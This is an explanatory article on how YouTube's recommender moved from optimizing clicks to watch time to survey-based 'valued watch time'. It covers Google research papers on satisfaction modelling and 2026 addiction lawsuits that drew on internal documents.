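# YouTube's move from watch time to survey-based "valued watch time"

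## YouTube's account of the move from clicks to watch time to surveys

Much of what people watch on YouTube, Google's video-sharing site, comes from its recommender, the system that chooses and ranks the videos offered to each viewer. Its recommendations fill the home page and the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering who has spent more than a decade building the system, wrote in a September 2021 post for YouTube, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, that recommendations account for more viewing than channel subscriptions or search.

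A computer cannot observe whether a viewer found a video worthwhile. Engineers therefore train a recommender to increase a proxy objective, such as clicks or minutes watched, that they can count and hope will rise and fall with what they care about. The best-known problem with proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. For example, clicks are decent evidence of interest until they determine which videos get an audience. Uploaders then have a reason to write misleading titles, which makes clicks worse evidence of interest.

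YouTube has changed its proxy objective twice. In 2012 it moved from clicks to watch time, the time a viewer spends watching. From the middle of that decade it added satisfaction surveys, which ask viewers to rate a recently watched video from one to five stars. Writers on badly chosen targets often cite the case. The blog essay *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, for instance, applies Goodhart's law to YouTube's watch-time goal. Most public information about why YouTube made these changes comes from the company, much of it from Goodrow, who argued for the first change and then ran the resulting system.

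### From clicks to watch time

When YouTube began building its recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by overall popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. Goodrow says that few people watched those videos and that most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. By early 2011, when he took over search and recommendations, the team had begun using machine learning to maximize clicks, and view counts rose sharply.

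The team then noticed that viewers often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which draws on an interview with Goodrow, gives the example of someone who searches for footage of a recent fight and lands on a man in his living room talking about it. Goodrow's 2021 post tells the same story about Wimbledon. A viewer looking for highlights clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise the match, but it shows a person in a bedroom discussing it. The next suggestion is another fan talking, and the viewer reaches the footage only after several more clicks. When clicks were the objective, each unwanted video counted as a success, so a viewer who needed five attempts appeared better served than one who found the match immediately.

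Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, and Goodrow describe the argument that followed inside the company in *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters* (2018). In September 2011 Goodrow sent the leadership an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time." Many people at Google disliked the idea. Google's search engine is designed to send people to their destination as fast as possible, whereas Goodrow's proposal was meant to keep them on YouTube. The change would also reduce views, the number that creators followed most closely, and it would cost money at first, because YouTube showed ads only before a video began and fewer starts meant fewer ads.

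Goodrow illustrated the disagreement to colleagues with two videos for someone who asks how to tie a bow tie. One teaches it quickly and precisely in a minute. The other is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and may not teach the viewer how to do it. Goodrow wanted to rank the ten-minute video first, arguing that viewers are "by definition" happier with even two minutes of it than with the whole of the short one. This is the weakest step in the company's case, because someone dressing for a wedding may well spend longer on the funny video and get less from it. Defining longer viewing as happier viewing rules out that outcome, which YouTube later used surveys to detect.

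Goodrow won the argument after six months. On March 15, 2012, YouTube launched a version of its suggested videos built around watch time, and views fell by about 20 percent in a day. Goodrow had expected the fall, because a system that no longer optimizes for clicks should produce fewer of them, so it is weak evidence of whether viewers were better or worse off. He told Business Insider that the number of visitors held steady and that watch time rose significantly. Some creators phoned to say the site must be broken. One, whose videos Goodrow called misleading, had quit a job to make them and could no longer pay the mortgage.

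YouTube explained the change publicly that August in a post for creators titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It said the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, even if viewers then abandoned them. The new one favored videos that would increase a viewer's total time on the site, counting the next video and the ones after it. YouTube said it made the change because more viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they had found, meant that creators had more engaged audiences, and created more opportunities for revenue. It added that time spent watching had risen immediately, but gave no figure. Such a rise would show that the system was meeting its new proxy objective, whether or not viewers were happier.

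The commercial motive was no secret, though the company's explanation put viewers first. *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, an April 2019 Bloomberg investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports more bluntly that in 2012 YouTube concluded that the more people watched, the more ads it could run. After the early loss of revenue, both YouTube's business interest and its theory of what viewers wanted favored longer viewing. The record from 2012 doesn't show which mattered more.

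Later that year YouTube extended its focus on watch time to search results. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* quotes the company's announcement, which presented this as a continuation of the change to suggested videos.

Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, announced a new company goal at a leadership meeting in Los Angeles in November 2012. People should be watching a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at that point. Goodrow was reassured that this was still less than 20 percent of the world's television viewing. According to The Information, managers told employees that the target would matter more than other metrics, including revenue. Goodrow recalled that from then on YouTube measured how everything it did affected watch time, although it accepted some losses, as when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos.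 In 2016 alone, engineers found around 150 small improvements, some of which raised watch time by as little as 0.2 percent. Even 150 gains of that size would compound to about 35 percent.

YouTube reached the billion hours in the fall of 2016. Goodrow announced the result in *You know what's cool?* in February 2017 and repeated the original reasoning, that time spent was a better guide than views to whether a viewer had enjoyed a video.

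### How a recommender learns to maximize watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) is the fullest public description of how YouTube put this into practice. According to the Daily Herald, the design it describes had gone into use in 2015. YouTube has changed its recommender since, but the paper shows exactly what optimizing for watch time can mean.

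The design had two stages. A first neural network picked a few hundred videos that might suit the viewer from among millions. A second network scored each of these, and the system showed the viewer those with the highest scores.

The first network learned from engagement signals, which are records of what viewers did rather than what they said. It counted a video that someone had watched to the end as a positive example. YouTube already had satisfaction surveys and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* explains that viewing records were orders of magnitude more plentiful, and that such explicit feedback was extremely sparse for less popular videos. The paper acknowledges that YouTube's engineers "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction" and describes recommendation as solving a "surrogate problem," or pursuing a proxy objective.

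Watch time was used in the second stage, ranking. The ranking network used a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome was whether a viewer clicked on a video when YouTube displayed it. Each display is called an impression. Ordinary logistic regression counts every impression once and learns the odds of a click, which are the clicks divided by the non-clicks. For a video with 1,000 impressions and 20 clicks, the odds are 20/980, or about 0.02.

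YouTube's engineers changed the weights so that the model predicted watch time instead of clicks. An impression without a click still counted once, but an impression with a click counted once for every second the viewer watched. If the 20 viewers in the example watch for 300 seconds on average, the clicked impressions have a total weight of 6,000 instead of 20, and the learned odds become 6,000/980, or about 6.1. This is close to the true average watch time per impression, which is 6,000/1,000, or 6.0 seconds.

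The appendix to *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) contains the algebra. For *N* impressions and *k* clicks, with *T<sub>i</sub>* the watch time after click *i*:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{\text{average watch time per impression}}{1 - k/N}$$

The fraction *k/N* is the click rate. At the example's rate of 2 percent, the odds overstate the true average by about 2 percent. YouTube's actual click rate is around 1 percent, according to the appendix. The shortcut works because people click on very little of what a recommender shows them. If they clicked on half of it, the odds would be twice the true average.

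In a second invented example, a video has a misleading thumbnail, and 50 of the 1,000 viewers who see it click and then leave after 20 seconds. Its odds are 1,000/950, or about 1.1. A recommender trained on clicks would rank this video above the first, which got 20 clicks, while one trained on watch time would rank it far below, which is the improvement YouTube wanted.

If 40 viewers click on the one-minute bow tie lesson and watch all of it, its odds are 2,400/960, or 2.5. It also ranks below the first video, although twice as many people clicked on it and all of them finished it. The calculation doesn't account for whether anyone learned to tie a bow tie.

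YouTube's testing could not have shown that watch time was the wrong thing to increase. The engineers relied on A/B tests for the final judgment of any new model. These tests randomly assign users to two versions of a system and compare the results, which here were click-through rates, watch time and other measures of engagement. They could show only how well a model increased those measures. The engineers did not consider it their job to decide whether watch time was the right goal. "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric," Paul Covington said at a conference in March 2017, the Daily Herald reported. Product was a separate division of YouTube.

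### From watch time to surveys

The first change launched on March 15, 2012, but the second has no single launch date, and people speaking for YouTube have dated it differently. Wojcicki wrote in *Stretch* that the company began to factor satisfaction into its recommendations "as early as 2015," using surveys, likes and dislikes. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, quote a spokeswoman who said that YouTube changed the algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction," measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In the Bloomberg investigation of the same month, a spokeswoman said that a measure of "social responsibility" based on shares, likes and dislikes dated from late 2016. The investigation dates a metric named "responsibility," which included survey answers, to 2017.

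These statements may all be true, since YouTube runs many experiments at once and could have added the signals in stages, or to different parts of the site at different times. But in the engineers' 2016 paper, the ranking network still predicted watch time, so any use of surveys in 2015 was probably small.

Wojcicki explained the change by saying that two videos watched for ten minutes each add the same watch time, but one may make the viewer happier. Goodrow said in 2021 that "not all watchtime is equal." Goodrow had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving a recipe, and YouTube did not want viewers to regret their time. Bergen and Shaw put more weight on outside pressure. They wrote that YouTube, after a series of scandals, wanted to reward videos that advertisers and the public could accept, and that critics inside and outside the company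 complained that the pursuit of watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive material.

In April 2019, Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time," meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. Unnamed people familiar with the plans said that YouTube had not yet settled how quality watch time would work, and that the two metrics influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay as well as recommendations. YouTube declined to comment on the metrics and did not say whether it had given up watch time.

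Bergen and Shaw also reported an objection to relying on viewers' opinions at all, from Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University. Lewis pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had more than 30 likes for every dislike. People who choose to watch extremist videos tend to approve of them, so such videos will not score poorly on a metric built on viewer feedback. Goodrow later conceded much the same point, writing that someone may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still would not want to recommend it. The company uses separate human ratings for such material, and these can overrule the satisfaction signals.

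In a September 2021 post, Goodrow finally defined "valued watchtime" (YouTube's spelling) as time spent on videos that the viewer considers valuable. YouTube surveys viewers, who rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only videos rated four or five stars as valuable. It also asks viewers why they gave a high or low rating, for example whether a good video was inspirational or meaningful.

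Most viewings never receive a rating, so YouTube trained a satisfaction model on the survey answers it does get to predict how viewers would have rated the rest. As a standard check, the company compares the model's predictions with answers left out of the training. This shows whether the model can predict the ratings of people who answer surveys, but it is harder to know whether it can do so for people who ignore them.

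If a viewer spends 40 minutes on a video and gives it three stars, then spends 20 minutes on another and gives it five, watch time is 60 minutes and valued watch time is 20. The surveys determine which minutes count, and valued watch time is the sum of those minutes. A viewer who gives the one-minute bow-tie lesson five stars contributes one minute, while a viewer who sits through the ten-minute comedy and gives it four stars contributes ten. Valued watch time would exclude minutes spent on the comedy by people it annoyed, but it would still rank a pleasant long video above an excellent short one.

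Goodrow presented valued watch time as something YouTube measures, and did not write that the recommender maximizes it. His post lists survey answers as one signal among several, along with clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, and the importance of each depends on the viewer. For example, if someone shares every video, including those they rate one or two stars, the system learns to discount that person's shares. An official YouTube page online in January 2022 repeated the definition of valued watch time, but also said that longer watch time suggests viewers found a video more valuable. YouTube was therefore still using watch time as a proxy for value, alongside surveys.

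### The position in 2026

On a help page for creators that was online in early 2026, YouTube says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. The signals YouTube names include survey responses, how much of a video people watch, and what they ignore or dismiss.

Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, gave more detail in an interview that YouTube published on September 1, 2026, on Creator Insider, its channel for creators. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he said the objective is long-term value to the viewer, which YouTube judges by whether people come back and feel that the platform delivered. Coming back is itself an engagement signal, so YouTube still judges value partly by behavior. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," Beaupré said. A viewer may watch a video to the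 end waiting for a payoff that never comes, and OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* quotes Beaupré's conclusion: "which is why we bring in those surveys."

Asked which signal carries the most weight, Beaupré said that the weights differ from person to person, change over time for the same person, and depend on the device. Time spent may count differently on a television than on a phone, and a like or dislike may carry more information on a phone, where giving one takes less effort. If that is right, there is no single figure for how much surveys count. Beaupré gave no weights or satisfaction data that outsiders could check, and the interviewer was a YouTube employee.

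Dislikes were one of the signals on Goodrow's 2021 list, but in June 2026 YouTube announced that it was removing the dislike button from Shorts, its short-form videos, and replacing the thumbs-up with a heart. It will rely instead on two existing options, "Not Interested" and "Don't recommend this channel." YouTube said that dislikes were ambiguous, because viewers had told it that the button could mean anything from poor sound to personal taste. It also cited experiments in support of the change, but did not give their size or length. PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts removes dislike button, adds heart icon and 2x speed* dates the announcement to June 25 and notes that longer videos and live streams keep the button. YouTube now asks viewers who choose "Not Interested" on a Short why they chose it. Both negative options are in a menu, while the heart is on the player, so YouTube may get fewer complaints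 about Shorts but more detail in each.

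## Google's experiments in predicting survey answers and training on them

YouTube has said publicly which signals its recommender uses, but not how it combines them. Google's engineers give more detail in research papers, which describe how they predict survey answers and train recommenders on the predictions.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a ranking system for the videos that YouTube suggests beside the one playing. The ranker in the 2016 paper had predicted only watch time. The 2019 system separately predicted engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. It multiplied these predictions into one score, using weights that engineers tuned by hand. People at YouTube therefore decided how much watch time a better rating was worth, though the paper doesn't give the weights.

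The paper's main proposal was a network containing several sub-networks, called experts, that each prediction could weight differently. In live tests on YouTube, the largest version raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45 percent and a satisfaction metric based on survey ratings by 3.07 percent, compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network of the same size as the largest version raised them by only 0.1 and 1.89 percent. The tests don't show how much the surveys contributed, because every version predicted satisfaction.

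### Few answers, mostly from satisfied viewers

Training on surveys is difficult because viewers rarely answer them. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the response rate at about 2 percent. The platform also asks about only some viewings, so it gets one answer for every few thousand engagement signals.

The survey answers are still useful because they contain information that viewing records lack. The engineers analyzed more than two million rated viewings and compared the ratings with the fraction of each video watched. Higher ratings went with a higher median fraction, so watching to the end is some evidence of satisfaction. But ratings varied widely among videos that people had watched to the same fraction.

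Survey answers were scarce, and the people who gave them weren't typical. In the 2020 paper *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found that the more satisfied viewers were, the more likely they were to answer. A satisfaction model trained on the raw answers would therefore tend to overestimate the satisfaction of viewers who didn't answer.

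The engineers tried to correct this response bias with inverse propensity weighting, a standard technique in survey research. They trained the model to also predict how likely a viewer was to answer a survey about a given video, and gave more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond.

Suppose a site sends 1,000 surveys about music videos and 1,000 about news. Viewers are satisfied with 90 percent of the music videos and 50 percent of the news, so the true average is 70 percent. If people answer 4 percent of the music surveys and 1 percent of the news surveys, the site gets 40 answers about music, 36 of them satisfied, and 10 about news, 5 of them satisfied. In the raw answers, 41 out of 50 are satisfied, or 82 percent. Counting each music answer 25 times and each news answer 100 times gives 1,400 satisfied viewings out of 2,000, or the correct 70 percent.

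The correction works in this example because the type of video explains the whole difference in response rates. If satisfied news viewers were more likely to answer than dissatisfied ones, five satisfied answers out of ten would overstate satisfaction, and counting each answer 100 times would preserve the error. The technique corrects only for differences that the model's inputs capture. The engineers limited how large or small a weight could be, to keep a few answers from dominating the training, and accepted that this would leave some bias.

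In a live test, the corrected model significantly reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The reduction was largest among viewers who rarely answered surveys, while unsatisfying engagement rose slightly among those who answered most often. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe the same kind of correction in a survey model at TikTok.

### From predicted ratings to a reward

In the 2020 paper, predicted ratings were one input to the ranking. In the 2025 paper, they were part of the reward, the number that engineers train a reinforcement-learning system to maximize. That system was a candidate generator, one of several models that pick videos for the ranker to put in order.

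It built on a YouTube candidate generator described by Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992. The 2019 paper also mentioned improving user satisfaction, but gave clicks and watch time as example measures.

The new system was a single network with two outputs. The shared part condensed a viewer's history, the time of day, the device and similar details into a list of numbers. One output, called the policy, used these numbers to set the probability of recommending each video. The other, called the satisfaction model, combined them with information about a video to estimate the chance that the viewer would give it four or five stars. Sharing most of the network let the satisfaction model benefit from the much larger volume of viewing data. The engineers prevented training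 on survey answers from altering the shared part.

Most answers were favorable, so a model could do fairly well by predicting that viewers would like everything. The engineers therefore gave unsatisfied answers extra weight in training, and three or five times the normal weight worked best. They then rescaled the predictions to match the actual proportion of satisfied answers. This made the predictions accurate for people who answer surveys. The paper describes no correction for the 98 percent of surveys that go unanswered, although five of its authors had also worked on the 2020 paper.

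The engineers also tested which inputs helped to predict ratings. Time spent on a video predicted ratings less well than knowing which video it was. The viewer's history and circumstances alone worked as well as the video's identity, its creator and the time spent on it combined, and using all of these inputs together worked best.

The policy learned from records of past viewings. The reward for each viewing was a measure of engagement multiplied by the predicted chance of a good rating. Training made the policy more likely to recommend videos that had led to high rewards, including rewards from later viewings, which counted for less. Because the records reflected the choices of earlier recommenders, the engineers adjusted for how often those recommenders would have chosen each video. They began with engagement alone and added the predicted ratings only once the satisfaction model was reliable.

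The version that worked best had a threshold. If *e* is engagement and *p* is the predicted chance of a four- or five-star rating, the reward for a viewing was:

$$r = \begin{cases} e \times p & \text{if } p > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This example shows the effect of the threshold when engagement is measured in minutes watched. A viewer watches 20 minutes of video A, which has a 0.6 chance of a good rating, and 8 minutes of video B, which has a 0.9 chance.

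| Reward | Video A | Video B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minutes watched | 20 | 8 |
| Minutes × chance of a good rating | 12 | 7.2 |
| The same product, with the 0.75 threshold | 0 | 7.2 |

Under the plain product, A wins because it is longer, and would still win if its chance of a good rating fell to 0.4. In live tests, the plain product reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement. The threshold version performed considerably better.

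That result is a little surprising, because multiplying watch time by the probability of a good rating gives an estimate of valued watch time. Twenty minutes with a 60 percent chance of counting as valued are worth 12 valued minutes on average, which makes A the better recommendation by that measure, but the threshold puts B ahead. It ranks some long videos with middling chances of a good rating below videos that viewers will probably rate highly. Christakopoulou and colleagues explain that the system must clearly distinguish highly satisfying videos from the rest. Length still counts among the videos that pass the threshold. Twenty minutes with a 0.76 chance of a good rating would earn a reward of 15.2, more than twice that of B.

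### What the month-long test found

The engineers compared the new candidate generator with one trained on engagement alone, in an A/B test that ran for over a month.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---:|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

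The measured changes are small, but the engineers altered only one candidate generator and did not change the ranker. The smallest watch-time gains YouTube pursued in 2016 were similar in size.

The main results, in the first two rows, are partly predictions. The engineers estimated satisfaction across all viewings with a second model, which had a different design and different inputs from the one in the reward, and combined the estimates with engagement. But if both models learned from the same kind of survey answers, they could share a response bias that the test would not reveal.

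The recommender did better when its satisfaction model predicted whether a rating would be good than when it predicted the exact rating. The paper suggests that this might be because the model behind the metric had been trained in a similar way.

Likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence because they record what viewers did, and the engineers had not used them as inputs or training labels for the satisfaction model. Likes rose, while dislikes and dismissals fell. However, only a minority of viewers ever press these buttons.

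The paper doesn't report total watch time, so it is unclear whether the gain in satisfaction reduced it. Assuming the total consists of satisfied and unsatisfying engagement, it fell if more than about a fifth of it was unsatisfying. Satisfaction and watch time need not conflict, at least in the short run. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a ranker partly on questionnaire answers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. In a seven-day test, the ranker raised satisfaction and increased watch time by about half a percent.

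The 2025 paper doesn't name the platform on which the test ran. It was probably YouTube, because the authors did the work at Google and the comparison system was the one Chen and colleagues had built for YouTube. The work predates its 2025 publication, since Google's research site lists a version with the same abstract under 2021.

### Satisfaction as the ranker's main objective

*Learned Ranking Function*, a later paper by Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), strengthens the connection to YouTube. It describes a ranking system that YouTube launched first on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and Shorts. The system replaced a hand-designed formula for combining predictions with a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The main reward was viewers' satisfaction with what they watched. Wu, Chang and colleagues say this was similar to the reward-shaping paper's metric,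 which combined engagement with predicted survey answers.

By 2024, YouTube's engineers were training the ranker to increase something close to valued watch time, which Goodrow had presented in 2021 only as a measurement.

For each video, the network estimates the chance that the viewer will click on it rather than leave the page, and how much more satisfaction will follow from a click than from leaving. Leaving can have value because the viewer may find something good later through search or the home page. The first version improved the engineers' metric of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent over the old formula. A better model of how people move down a list of suggestions added another 0.66 percent.

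In a further experiment, the engineers set the value of leaving to zero. Satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent, but satisfaction credited to the watch page's own suggestions rose by 0.2 percent, so the engineers would have adopted the change if they had judged the system only by that page.

The ranker also has secondary objectives, and engineers require some of them to stay above a minimum. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube now sets the weights for several of these automatically. The method looks for the smallest weights that keep each measure above its minimum, and repeats the search regularly as the system and its viewers change. In one test, a change to the ranker that would have reduced a secondary measure by 13.4 percent reduced it by only 2.25 percent with automatic weights. The paper identifies that measure only as "a video property." The method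 automates some of the tuning that engineers did by hand in 2019, but people still choose the objectives and the minimums.

### Separating enjoyment from video length on Shorts

Watch time is especially hard to interpret on Shorts, where videos play in a continuous feed and viewers don't choose each one. Someone may keep watching because they enjoy a video or because they aren't paying attention. Length is another problem, because 15 seconds is all of a 15-second video but only a quarter of a one-minute video. Ranking by time watched therefore favors long videos, while ranking by the fraction watched favors short ones.

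In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) treat watch time, likes, shares, negative feedback and survey-style answers as noisy measurements of a hidden value, namely how much a viewer prefers a particular video in a particular context. They use surveys as one source of evidence about this value, whereas valued watch time uses surveys to define value. They specify that the hidden value is not long-term value to the viewer.

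Their model has two paths. The first receives only the video's length, the viewer's general habits and details of the session. From these it predicts each signal, for example that a viewer will probably finish a very short video. The second path uses all the available information and reduces it to three numbers, which represent how much of the video the viewer will watch, how likely the viewer is to react, and whether the reaction will be positive or negative.

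The model predicts each signal by adding the outputs of the two paths. The engineers train the first path separately, which encourages the second to learn what length and habit cannot explain. The ranking score comes only from the second path. It uses that path's outputs for consumption and for positive or negative reaction, but omits the likelihood of reacting, because a person who reacts often may be either pleased or annoyed.

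In the engineers' tests, predicted watch time rose with video length, but the consumption number stayed roughly flat. The method therefore largely removes the advantage that long videos still have when the reward is minutes multiplied by satisfaction.

On past data, the new model predicted likes much better than the one YouTube had been using, scoring 0.319 compared with the old model's 0.252 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its typical error in predicting watch time was about 5 percent smaller. Dislikes remained very hard to predict, with the new model scoring 0.0054 and the old one 0.0038. The new model was worse at predicting whether viewers would finish a video, scoring 0.672 compared with the old model's 0.690.

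Predictions got worse for videos shorter than a minute and better for longer ones. The authors argue that the old model had inflated its scores by relying on people's tendency to finish short videos, and that the new one captures real preference better. That is plausible, but better predictions of behavior cannot confirm it, because nobody can observe the hidden value to check the model's estimate.

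There is some evidence that the third number distinguishes good reactions from bad ones. In three separately trained models, it differed by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations between videos that viewers liked and videos that drew negative feedback. However, the engineers had trained the models on the same kinds of signals, including the dislikes that YouTube is dropping from Shorts.

In a 14-day A/B test on Shorts, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67 percent and did not significantly change the measures that the engineers monitored as safeguards. It also improved new videos' ability to attract early engagement and reach a wider audience by more than 2 percent. Chang and colleagues do not define viewer enjoyment or say whether the metric uses survey answers, so the 2.67 percent is not comparable with the 0.23 percent rise in satisfied engagement in the earlier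 test.

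## Court records and outside audits

Google's papers report results on measures that the company designed and chose to publish. Lawsuits over social media addiction have since forced it to hand over internal documents and its executives to testify under oath. Outside researchers have also tested the recommender with volunteers and simulated viewers.

### The Los Angeles trial

In February 2026 Goodrow testified in a lawsuit that a 20-year-old Californian, known in court as K.G.M., brought against Meta and YouTube. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," Goodrow told the jury, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*. "It's designed to give people the most value."

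K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed Goodrow company documents describing engagement as a priority and pressed him about the old goal of a billion hours a day. Goodrow's answer described YouTube as it is now, so it doesn't conflict with a target the company reached in 2016. He also said YouTube would regard relentless scrolling as a failure, because people should be able to watch what they want "as quickly as possible every time." He agreed that children should not lose sleep over YouTube, and said this was why the company had built viewing timers and prompts to take a break.

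On March 25 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Newswav reports that the jury held Meta 70 percent responsible and YouTube 30 percent.

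The jury did not rule on the ranking formula. A US law known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which starts another video when one ends. Jurors could find YouTube negligent without deciding whether its recommender maximized watch time, valued watch time or something else. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had also barred expert witnesses from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). K.G.M. began using YouTube at six, around 2012, and grew up with both the watch-time recommender and the survey-based one, so the verdict doesn't show whether the second was any better for her.

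Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on June 9, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. YouTube filed a notice of appeal on July 13, with its arguments to follow in later filings. Civil appeals in California often take more than a year, and this one appears to be pending as of December 2026. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Snap settled with two plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* gives March 16, 2027, as the date for the next round.

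School districts are suing the same companies in federal court in Oakland, California, over the cost of dealing with harm to students. Fortune (2026) counts about 1,200 similar cases. The first to approach trial, from Breathitt County, Kentucky, ended in May 2026 when all four defendants settled, for a total of $27 million according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. The next test case is from Tucson, Arizona, and Daily Journal reports that the plaintiffs expect a trial in January 2027. No federal jury has yet reached a verdict on the districts' claims against YouTube.

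### Watch time in the internal documents

The federal litigation has made many of YouTube's internal documents public, mostly as excerpts that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected. The longest account is in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which the districts' lawyers argue that the purpose of the recommender "has been and continues to be keeping users engaged."

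Some of the lawyers' evidence predates the surveys. They quote a document containing the phrase "Watch time, and only watch time," also the subject line of Goodrow's 2011 email. The document accepts that pursuing watch time could mean "essentially ignoring the initial intention the user had when coming to YouTube." That is blunter than anything YouTube told creators in 2012, but it describes the policy YouTube announced. The lawyers also cite a 2015 document in which staff expected the billion-hour goal to bring in $15 billion in revenue.

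The evidence from 2018 and 2019 is more useful, because YouTube says it was optimizing for satisfaction by then. According to the Lieff Cabraser brief, the company's 2018 changes to the recommender together increased "YouTube Time," a metric made up mostly of watch time. The public version redacts the number of changes and the size of the increase. The metric resembles the measure of total time on the site that Bergen and Shaw reported in 2019. YouTube was evidently still measuring its success by time spent, though it may also have used other measures.

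In strategy papers for a 2019 meeting, staff equated engagement with "quantity of consumption." They proposed that YouTube continue to "optimize for getting people to initiate long video watching sessions" and add feeds that would encourage "more scrolling." These proposals are hard to reconcile with Goodrow's testimony about scrolling, though the company may not have adopted them.

The districts' lawyers accept that YouTube has optimized for satisfaction alongside watch time since 2016. But they argue, citing their algorithm expert, that YouTube often measures satisfaction through engagement, including time spent. They also point to the 2019 papers as evidence that watch time was still part of the satisfaction measure.

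This claim has some merit, since the reward that Google's engineers tested still rose with engagement. But the reward had a threshold, so a recommender trained on it would give up some watch time to avoid disappointing viewers. The lawyers' account of the algorithm leaves out valued watch time and the star-rating surveys, which are YouTube's best answer to the claim.

Their weakest evidence concerns the word "value." They note that YouTube witnesses described the recommender as a way to "drive value" for users, and argue that employees understood this to mean "viewer addiction." That phrase comes from a 2012 email in which an employee wrote that the goal "is not viewership, it's viewer addiction." John Harding, a YouTube vice president of engineering, testified that the email was about an app for making videos, which "wasn't even built for viewers," Newswav reports. He wasn't sure YouTube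 had ever released the app.

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, nevertheless presents the email in *YouTube* (2026) as a direct contradiction of Goodrow's testimony. The email is poor evidence of what the recommender maximizes today, because it is ambiguous, concerns a different product, and was written 14 years before Goodrow testified.

Google replied that "these cherry-picked, decade-old excerpts" misrepresent its work, and that they show its teams identifying problems in order to fix them. The complaint is fair for the 2012 email but less persuasive for the documents written between 2018 and 2024. In several of those, staff identified problems the company had not fixed.

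### Harms that staff linked to heavy viewing

The 2019 strategy papers contain the clearest admission of a conflict between use and wellbeing. Staff wrote that pushing for more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with the company's work on digital wellbeing. They listed late-night use, habitual heavy use and unintentional use as concerns that disproportionately affected people aged 13 to 24.

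In a 2018 document quoted by the Tech Oversight Project, YouTube staff had already estimated that about 10 percent of viewers aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, were habitual heavy users who regularly watched more than two hours a day. YouTube also estimated that about 7 percent of its teenage viewers watched past midnight on school nights. The Lieff Cabraser brief cites a similar survey-based estimate from another presentation and adds that 5 percent habitually watched for three hours.

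The Tech Oversight Project describes the 32 million as minors, although the age range runs to 24. The figures also measure viewing, not harm, and someone who watches for two hours may be glad they did. Staff noted that teenage "night owls" were 88 percent more likely to have emotional and behavioral problems, but this is a correlation. Troubled teenagers may stay up later and watch more because they are awake.

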